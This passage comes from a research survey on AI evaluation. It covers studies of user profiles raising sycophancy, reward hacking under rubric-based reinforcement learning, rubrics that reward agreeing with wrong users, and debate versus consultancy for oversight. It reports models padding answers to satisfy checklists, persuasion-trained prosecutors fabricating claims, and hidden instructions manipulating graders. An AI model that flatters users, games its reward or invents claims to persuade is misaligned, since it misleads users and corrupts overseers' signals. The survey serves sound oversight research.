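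Suppose a fifth of users choose the answer that agrees with their false claim 80% of the time, while the rest choose it 45% of the time. In the pooled data, agreement wins 52% of comparisons. Under the earlier RLHF formula, with β at 5, a model that originally agreed with false claims 20% of the time would do so about 27% of the time after training, whoever the user was. With a separate reward for each group, it would agree with the first group over 99% of the time and with the second about 8% of the time. The average would still be about 27%, but the users who prefer agreement would hardly ever be told they were wrong.

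This calculation assumes that the personal reward models are perfectly accurate and that the answering model knows the user's group. The available experiments concern a different stage, in which an already trained model reads about a user and then answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran such an experiment at Meta, with 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people from a public collection. Each message contained one claim and was meant to tempt a model into agreeing with the person when it should not. Every model answered the same messages preceded by different material, such as a one-paragraph profile of the person or a conversation of about 32,000 tokens.

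| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| A technical conversation | −1.45 |
| The person's own profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The person's own conversation | +1.7 |
| A very different person's conversation | +2.2 |
| The person's own profile and conversation | +3.53 |

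Without any of this material, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average. The matching profile raised the rate for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The mismatched profile had no statistically significant effect, so the presence of a profile was not enough to cause the increase.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement with factual claims by about 5 points. This is the clearest harm from influence, since a paragraph about a person rarely bears on whether a claim about the world is true. The increase was about 6 points for people's beliefs about themselves and about 12 for claims about the nature of AI, such as whether the model has feelings for the user.

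The conversation results complicate the explanation, because another person's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own, while a technical conversation of similar length reduced it. Personal talk may therefore make models more agreeable even when it reveals nothing true about the user. The profile also had less effect when it was further from the question. Placing a technical conversation between them reduced the profile's added effect from 6.97 points to 3.87.

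Some profiles describe a person who likes others to support their views or finds disagreement uncomfortable. A model that agrees more with such a person is, in a sense, following a stated preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how strongly each profile expressed this preference. Without profiles, models agreed slightly less often with the messages written for more approval-seeking people, but this difference disappeared once the models could read the profiles. This is consistent with the models acting on the stated preference, although the researchers warn that differences among the messages may explain the pattern.

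The researchers expect the experiment to overstate what happens in ordinary use, because invented people express their preferences more plainly than real ones and because they designed each message to be relevant to its persona. They switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results do not show whether longer reasoning would help.

### Profiles of real users

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations between 38 American college students and a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini. Over two weeks, the students asked an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic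 if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile in which a language model had summarized that history. The table shows estimated effects in percentage points, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Added by conversation history | Added by memory profile |
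|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | n.s. |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | n.s. | n.s. |

For the first three models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that introduced the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. They found that agreement rose by 5 to 15 points in three models even when the context consisted of unrelated, machine-written conversations.

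Agreement was not significantly related to how accurately a model inferred a student's personality. This seems to conflict with the Meta experiment, in which only the matching profile had a clear effect. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular persona, so the matching profile was relevant to the message's claim, whereas the Reddit conflicts had nothing to do with the students' lives.

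The two studies measured how profiles affect the models that write answers, so they also leave the effect on evaluators untested. A language model acting as judge may be influenced in the same way, particularly if it is instructed to reward personalization, but its task is different and the effect might be smaller.

### Irrelevant facts

Context can also do harm without making a model more agreeable. In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, Askour and Merimi (2026) tested this with a system that recommends products from a Saudi home-furnishing retailer's catalogue. Two invented customers asked for help renovating a bedroom to make it feel more spacious. The researchers gave the system up to five facts about the retailer's situation, in all 32 combinations, and repeated each combination five times per customer.

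They classified two of the facts as relevant, a competitor's bedroom promotion and a TikTok trend for mirrors. The other three concerned candles, a sofa supplier's bankruptcy and surplus wallpaper. They then rated how appropriate the recommendations were from 0 to 1, averaging scores for serving the request, reflecting the relevant facts and obeying the service's rules.

A relevant fact raised the score by 0.023 on average, and an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034. The instructions told the model to judge which facts were relevant, but it did so unevenly. It largely ignored the sofas, sometimes searched for candles without recommending them, and recommended wallpaper even though the rules excluded it. The recommendations still suited a bedroom. Irrelevant facts lowered the score mainly by making the searches less consistent, so that they returned different products each time and sometimes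 missed the ones that fit the relevant facts.

For each customer, a subset of the five facts also scored higher than all five together, at 0.94 against 0.88 for one customer and 0.92 against 0.76 for the other. Those gaps are within the variation between repeated runs, so the averages for relevant and irrelevant facts are stronger evidence. The main experiment used one small model and a single request. A check of 50 cases with GPT-6 Astra found an effect in the same direction.

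The facts in this study concerned the shop, so its results aren't direct evidence about flattery or users' opinions. But they suggest that when an evaluator is given an entire profile and told to disregard whatever is irrelevant, the unnecessary details may make its scores less accurate, even if nothing in the profile sways it towards the user.

### Withholding opinions

A natural compromise is to give the reward model a user's tastes and circumstances but withhold their opinions. Its input could then include the user's preference for formal prose or their kidney disease, but not how they vote or which medicines they believe are safe. In the example with answers A, B and C, this would lose no useful information if the groups differed only in taste. It would lose useful information in the back-pain example, where the user's false belief is a reason to warn against ibuprofen.

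The Meta experiment does not show how much this would help, because the researchers always supplied either the whole profile or none of it. Part of the 7-point increase might come from stated opinions, and part from the description of the person's life.

The larger difficulty is that a model can infer opinions from the rest of a user's conversations. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess each student's political views from two weeks of ordinary use, mostly for things like writing help, coursework and everyday advice. The students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models also declined more often when asked to guess about politics than about personality.

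Each model also explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The prompt did not mention the student's politics. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point more similar to their views when the model had guessed their politics very accurately than when it had been unable to guess.

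A few harmless facts can reveal a withheld opinion. Suppose 30% of users hold some opinion, and 60% of them share a certain taste, compared with 20% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a user with that taste has a 56% chance of holding the opinion. A second fact that is equally informative, and independent of the first within each group, raises the chance to 79%. A profile with a dozen such facts could make the opinion nearly certain.

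When the user variable is learned, there may be no explicit statement of opinion to withhold. Training shapes z to predict the user's choices, so if people choose answers that match their politics, z will tend to encode their politics. A developer can delete a sentence from a written profile, but has no obvious way to tell which numbers in z to change.

A developer could check for this with a group of users who have disclosed their political opinions. The developer would give the reward model their filtered profiles and have it score the same set of politically slanted answers for each user. If the scores still followed the users' politics, the filter would have failed. The developer could then remove the facts that made the inference possible, but those facts may be useful elsewhere. A user's religion, for example, can predict their political views, but it can also determine which recipes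 suit them.

The line between a taste and an opinion is also unclear. "I like encouragement" is a taste, and a reward model trained to reflect it may favour answers that encourage a bad plan. "I don't trust doctors" is an opinion, but an evaluator may need it to recognize that "ask your doctor" is unlikely to be enough for this user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. This avoids the problem of inference for questions whose answers are the same for everyone, such as whether vaccines cause autism. But other factual answers depend on the user. Whether heavy lifting is safe, for example, can depend on the user's last operation. For a question like that, the developer would have to pick the operation out of the profile and show the evaluator only that.

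## Fixed rubrics compared with overall expert judgment

A developer can use a rubric to restrict what an evaluator may reward, instead of deciding which parts of a user's profile the evaluator should see.

### From a checklist to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. A language model acting as judge decides whether each criterion holds for the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0). The reward is

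reward = [sum over desired features of w·g + sum over faults of |w|·(1 − g)] / sum of all |w|

An answer earns a criterion's weight by including a desired feature or avoiding a fault, and its total score lies between 0 and 1.

Recall the user with a sore back and kidney disease, who dislikes strong drugs and wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe. An invented rubric for that message might score the three possible answers like this:

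| Criterion | Weight | Ibuprofen answer | Paracetamol answer | Opioid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that kidney disease makes ibuprofen risky | +5 | no | yes | yes |
| Names another painkiller | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Refers the user to a doctor | +2 | no | no | yes |
| Says ibuprofen is safe for this user | −5 | yes | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The rubric handles the false claim well, because the answer that agrees with the user gets no points however confident it sounds. But the opioid answer scores higher than the paracetamol answer, because whoever wrote the rubric forgot to include the user's dislike of strong drugs. An evaluator using overall judgment might have noticed that dislike.

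A rubric sets the criteria and their weights, but the evaluator still decides whether each criterion is met, and that decision can be influenced. Human raters show a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises their ratings on separate criteria. Model judges have cruder weaknesses. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a test in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts.

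### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge the same kind of work with and without a rubric. They used 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble work at large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

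The comparison needed a standard of quality that came from neither method, so the researchers created one. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take positions, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, alternated between the two methods. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score three outputs, one from each level. On the next, the lawyer saw three outputs in pairs and picked the better of each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

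| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

To compute the rank correlation, the researchers averaged the rubric scores for each level of a task and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the pairwise choices. The correlation for a task is 1 if the scores put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they put them in the reverse order.

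The difference between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the difference between 67% and 54% because pooling cancels independent errors. The lawyers made about 17 pairwise choices for each pair of levels in a task. If each choice is right two times in three and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Pooling does not help a rubric whose criteria miss the difference in quality, since every lawyer applies the same criteria. The pooled figure matters more for a reward model fitted to many judgments, while the share of correct pairs matters more for a judge that sees each answer once.

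Scores on individual criteria show where the rubrics lost information. When the researchers compared outputs from two levels on a single criterion, both outputs got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Between excellent and intermediate outputs, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items concerned the six qualities that the researchers had varied, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. An output could therefore argue in more depth without earning more points.

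The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, and its rubric scores failed for a different reason. It gave better outputs more points for their merits (on average 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3, from the lowest level to the highest) but also deducted more for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Excellent outputs scored above intermediate ones on 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. A different rubric could evidently have kept more of the information, at least for this judge. For the lawyers, dropping the deductions raised that percentage only from 57% to 63%.

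### How much of the lead is length

The better outputs were also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers might have been rewarding length. To check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker output in some pairs to make it the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

Suppose that being longer adds L percentage points to an output's chance of winning, being shorter subtracts the same amount, and all the other differences between the outputs add Q. Then

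50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original advantage goes with length, and with equal lengths the lawyers would pick the excellent output about 57% of the time. That is not much better than the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, however, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate of Q is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

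Some of the preference for length may be good judgment. A longer memo can cover an exception the client needs to know about, and rewriting an output to reach a word count may change more than its length. Yang and colleagues therefore cannot say how far the pairwise choices reflected expertise rather than the kind of influence a rubric is meant to exclude.

The intended order is an assumption, since it rests on what one model did when told to be excellent. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the supposedly better output only 55.7% of the time, perhaps because they judged less carefully or were less impressed by it. Real work also tends to be good in some respects and poor in others, whereas here all six qualities rose together. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap between the methods on outputs with mixed qualities, but the lawyers did not judge any of these. The rubrics came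 with the tasks, and nobody had adjusted them to detect the differences the prompts created.

I therefore take the experiment as good evidence that these rubrics discarded information that lawyers use, but as weak evidence of how much. *SoK* limits the lesson to ranking answers by quality, and cites a study of American law exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading. An exam also needs a pass mark, which a ranking alone does not provide. This matters less for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores.

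### Rubrics in training

Yang and colleagues did not train any models, but they cite some training results that favour rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that, in medicine and science, models trained on rubric scores outperformed those trained on a judge's overall ratings. Other work they cite found that rubric-trained models followed instructions better than models trained with a reward model fitted to preferences.

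The results in medicine and science are compatible with those from the lawyers. In medicine and science, the rubrics beat a judge who rated one answer at a time on a fixed scale, which people generally find harder than choosing between two answers. Good criteria are also easier to write for questions that have a clear reference answer. Yang and colleagues doubt that the same holds in law, where experts dispute what the reference answer should be.

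Separate criteria could help training by identifying what was good about an answer. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that an ordinary rubric reward loses this advantage by combining all the verdicts into one number. For example, suppose a rubric for short stories has four equally weighted criteria, and one story is better on dialogue and plot while another is better on character and originality. Both get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them.

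Their method introduces the criteria gradually. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. An answer's reward on a criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a criterion, which gets half the total weight while the older ones share the other half. If dialogue is the newest of the four criteria, it has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. The story with better dialogue and plot then gets 2/3 and the other story 1/3, so the model can learn about dialogue while the older criteria still affect the reward.

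Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write fiction. Human judges preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. On a benchmark where GPT-5.2 compared the stories, the new method won 73.9% of comparisons against the original model, while ordinary rubric training won 57.5% and stopped improving within a few hundred steps. The two methods differ in both the pairwise judging and the gradual schedule, so these results alone do not isolate the benefit of separating the criteria. But they suggest that developers can combine criteria with comparisons by listing what matters and having the judge compare answers on each item.

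### Longer answers that satisfy the list

Fixed criteria can also fail to keep influence out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and used either a weak or a strong model as the judge. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results.

Some of the gains came from the judge's mistakes. The researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge since the last checkpoint were rejected by all three checking models. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, for example by giving a diagnosis without the required reason for it.

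A better judge does not solve the other problem, the incomplete rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

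The researchers explain this by how the rubrics distributed their weight:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards including something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Penalizes faults or checks correctness | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A rubric's author can list the facts and warnings that an answer should include, but can hardly list every way it might be misleading or bloated. A model can therefore gain by adding anything that might match an item. Based on the averages in the table, the extra inclusions raised the reward by about 13 points out of 100. The model would have lost only about 4 of those points if it had failed every criterion against misleading or bloated answers.

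Such padding is a form of influence. The fixed list kept the judge from rewarding an impressive tone, but also from marking down an answer for being too long. Adding penalties does not simply solve this, because GPT-5.4's deductions in the legal experiment cancelled the credit that better outputs had earned.

The judgments without a rubric also came from models, which may share a bias toward short answers, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. They found that longer answers, more false claims and higher scores for inclusion occurred together, but did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

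The same problem affects some of the evidence for rubrics. HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations, scores answers with rubrics that doctors wrote, and about 76% of the rubrics' weight rewards answers for including something. Motwani and colleagues report that their method improved HealthBench scores by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on a subset of the test. Training with Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge also kept raising a model's HealthBench score, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on HealthBench too. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers improved overall. People's preference for the stories produced with Motwani and colleagues' method is better evidence of overall improvement.

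### Criteria that reward agreement

A rubric can even contain criteria that reward influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values from a catalogue of those that language models express in real conversations. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". Those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

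For each value, the researchers also had a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics and another on a neutral judge, then used the grader described earlier to measure how often each copy agreed inappropriately. The rate averaged 39.88% after training on the rubrics for the values and 36.93% after training on the rubrics for their opposites. It was 37.89% after training on the neutral judge.

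All 20 emphasized rubrics produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposite rubrics. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points, and the gap for supportiveness was 5.98. About 2 points of the average gap came from the emphasized rubrics raising agreement above the neutral result, and the rest came from the opposite rubrics lowering it. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped.

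The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, some emphasized rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also used a single small model, so it gives little idea of how often this happens in practice, but it shows that a judge can follow a rubric faithfully and still train a model to agree with people who are wrong.

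Anyone who reads the social harmony rubric before training can see the clause about factual errors that causes the bias and delete it. A similar bias in a reward model fitted to votes isn't written down, so a developer would have to find it by measuring how the model scores different answers. This advantage of rubrics depends on somebody reading the criteria, which may number in the thousands across a training set.

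### Rubrics for one question or one person

A rubric written for one question can include details that a general one would miss, but it still does not capture everything. The legal rubrics and those Mahmoud and colleagues used were all question-specific, yet they left out important aspects of quality. On HealthBench, Motwani and colleagues' method also outperformed training with question-specific rubrics.

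Yang and colleagues mention another approach, in which the criteria come from pairwise comparisons and change during training. If a judge prefers a shorter answer that scores lower on the current list, the developer can look for the reason and add it as a criterion. This uses overall judgment to find criteria missing from the list, but it can also reintroduce influence, since the judge may have preferred that answer for its tone.

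Some of what a question-specific rubric leaves out depends on the person who asked. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models without a user's profile picked the answer that suited the user 70% to 75% of the time, partly because good structure and useful detail suit most people. A judge with the user's true criteria picked it about 98% to 99% of the time. A personal rubric could therefore recover at most about 25 points on this test. In practice, a developer has to infer the true criteria, which are available here only because they define the benchmark's right answers.

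Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, do this from texts the user has written. A language model reads some of them and proposes criteria, each about a single feature of style, structure or content. The method can be set to keep only the criteria that all of these texts satisfy. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write criteria that separate the user's own text from other models' imitations. Its reward includes the product, over all the imitations, of

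σ(κ · (score of the user's text − score of the imitation))

Here σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and κ sets how steeply that number changes with the difference. Because the reward is a product, it is low if even one imitation satisfies the criteria better than the user's own text.

The table shows how often a text met every criterion in the user's rubric, for one version of the method. The plain model was not tuned to imitate the user and did not retrieve examples of the user's writing. The last column shows the gap between the user's text and the best imitation when a much larger model without this training wrote the rubric.

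| Type of text | User's own text | Best imitation | Plain model | Gap, trained rubric writer | Gap, untrained rubric writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% | +7.8 | +0.4 |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% | +1.8 | −2.2 |

The learned rubrics easily distinguished the user's writing from the plain model's, but only narrowly from the best imitation. That gap may be narrow partly because the strongest imitations came from models trained for this task. Training the rubric writer clearly helped, since the untrained one barely separated the user's writing from model-written text and failed to produce any usable rubric for 13% to 19% of users.

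Qiu and colleagues also gave a judge the same history but asked for an overall rating instead. The judge did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, but it rated some generic Reddit posts above the user's own and showed no clear pattern on headlines. As in medicine and science, explicit criteria did better than overall ratings of one text at a time. The researchers did not report results for a judge that used the history to compare two texts directly. The legal results suggest that such a judge would have been a stronger alternative to explicit criteria.

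These rubrics also recover only some of what a general rubric loses. They describe how a person writes, which may differ from what that person wants to read. Someone who writes terse reviews may still want a detailed explanation of a medicine. The consistency check favours habits that appear in every text, so it is poorly suited to finding a fact such as kidney disease, which may come up once and matter for only a few questions. A developer would still need to add such facts from the message or profile to that question's rubric.

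A learned rubric may also reward habits that it should not. If a user's posts always take their own side in a quarrel, a learned criterion might reward taking the user's side, much like the supportiveness rubric. The developer could read the criterion and remove it, as with any rubric. Qiu and colleagues used their rubrics only to evaluate texts, so it is unknown whether a model trained on them would learn to serve the user better or, like the medical model, to satisfy the rubric.

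## Judging with and without the arguments

Besides using a rubric to limit what an evaluator may reward, a developer can limit which arguments for an answer the evaluator sees. Many answers include such arguments, such as the steps of a mathematical solution or the reasons for choosing one painkiller over another, and these can inform the evaluator or mislead it. Researchers have measured both effects by comparing judges who see no arguments with judges who see arguments for one side or both.

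### A story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The judges never saw the story. In one condition, they saw only the question and the two answers. In another, called consultancy, a language model that had read the story argued for one answer and took questions. It had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when. In the third, called debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

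Advocates could quote the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. A lone advocate had the same word limit as two debaters combined, so the conditions did not differ in length.

| Judges | No argument | One advocate | Two opposed advocates | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

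In this experiment, both human and model judges were 28 percentage points more accurate after a debate than with no argument, which is a measure of the information they lose when no one argues. When only one side argued, the gain was 10 points smaller for people and 22 points smaller for models.

Accuracy drops so much without the arguments because these judges had almost no other information, and a guess between two options is right half the time. As the last column shows, hearing the arguments was only a substitute for reading the story. The figure for people in that column is an estimate based on earlier readers who answered the same kind of question.

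### What a lone advocate is worth

Suppose a judge accepts the advocate's answer with probability R when the advocate is right and with probability F when the advocate is wrong. If the advocate is right half the time, then

accuracy = ½·R + ½·(1 − F) = ½ + ½·(R − F)

Accuracy therefore depends only on how much more often a right advocate succeeds than a wrong one. The gap was 56 points for the people in the experiment and only 8 for the models. Laux's defence of lobbying depends on a similar gap between good and bad projects.

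Real advocates are wrong less than half the time, so the experiment makes one-sided argument look worse than it often is. If the advocate is right with probability c, accuracy becomes c·R + (1 − c)·(1 − F). A judge who accepts 90% of what any advocate claims is 50% accurate when c is 50%, and 77% accurate when c is 84%. Despite the higher accuracy, this judge's verdicts are worthless as a training signal because they reward wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

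Something close to this happened in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which let the advocate choose its side. The advocate chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges, all language models, found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, judges did a little worse on questions where the advocate was right and much better on questions where it was wrong.

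The same study repeated the assigned-side comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over no argument was much less reliable. On tasks where only the advocates had the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the text helped more. On tasks where the judge had the same material as the advocates, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and two other judges, the weakest one and the model that was also debating, did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has small or no benefits on these tasks for judges moderately weaker than the debaters.

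### Stronger advocates and contested claims

Later studies use more capable models and questions on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the benefit was greatest for those who started with mainstream beliefs. Models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding people.

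In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. No tool verified its claims. About half of the 507 people in the study began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. The table shows accuracy before and after the argument. The researchers gave the models in the table no starting belief.

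| Judge | Arguments heard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Both sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Both sides | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both sides | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One side | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Both sides | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people is statistically significant but probably smaller than it looks, because the people who heard a debate happened to start below chance, and guessing again would have brought them up to 50% on average. Measured from 50%, debate added about 8 points. The lone advocate added nothing, though it had added 18 points in the story experiment, where it was wrong just as often. The lack of a quotation tool is a likely reason, but the questions and judges also differed.

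Hearing arguments had mixed effects on models that already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, and several others hardly changed. Sonnet 4 became less accurate after hearing one side and apparently also after hearing both, though the second drop falls just short of significance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief, debate moved it slightly further towards that belief. A single advocate moved it away from the belief in both cases, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false.

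A judge's own knowledge also affects how well the judge resists a single AI system. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded unsure people of truths and falsehoods equally well, so R and F in the formula were about equal. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so confidence offers limited protection.

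*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why debate works for some judges and fails for others. It tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairings where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

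*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advocates work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by about 3% for two stronger ones. Apparently, the conflict helps judges who can follow it, while a weaker judge does better with a summary of what both sides accept.

### What happens when training rewards persuasion

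So far, the advocates have mostly been models as their developers released them. Feedback-based training further rewards whatever persuades the judge, which can change the value of an argument.

Khan and colleagues saw an early sign of this with a simple form of optimization. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model kept the most persuasive. This raised judges' accuracy in debate, because selection helped the advocate for the correct answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, selection helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones, so accuracy fell. The later study with nine tasks found only a weak benefit from stronger debaters, so the improvement in debate may not extend far beyond stories and quotations.

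A full training run shows how badly the one-sided case can go. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutor in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with a larger model as the juror. The prosecutor had three turns and a fixed list of evidence, and almost all of its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

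When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the average increase in that probability grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. By the end, the juror's probability averaged 96% over 100 test trials. A juror who is nearly certain in almost every case provides very little information about the strength of the evidence. Meanwhile, the prosecutor's fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

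When the researchers asked the trained models whether their own invented claims were true, the models often accepted them, and did so more often as training went on. This means that not all of the fabrications were deliberate lies. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with large changes in belief, but so was logical argument, so persuasion did not require invented claims. The reward did not depend on which of the two a model used.

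People have a similar weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A neutral chat served as the control. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who chose the policies, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

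The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, and coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

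The effects were real but faded. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence over the control, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An evaluator's score goes into training straight away, so the immediate effect is the one that matters.

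These experiments suggest that someone scoring a long, dense answer will tend to give credit for the number of claims in it and will seldom notice which are false. They do not show that persuasion made people less accurate, because policy attitudes cannot be marked right or wrong.

### Adding an opponent to training

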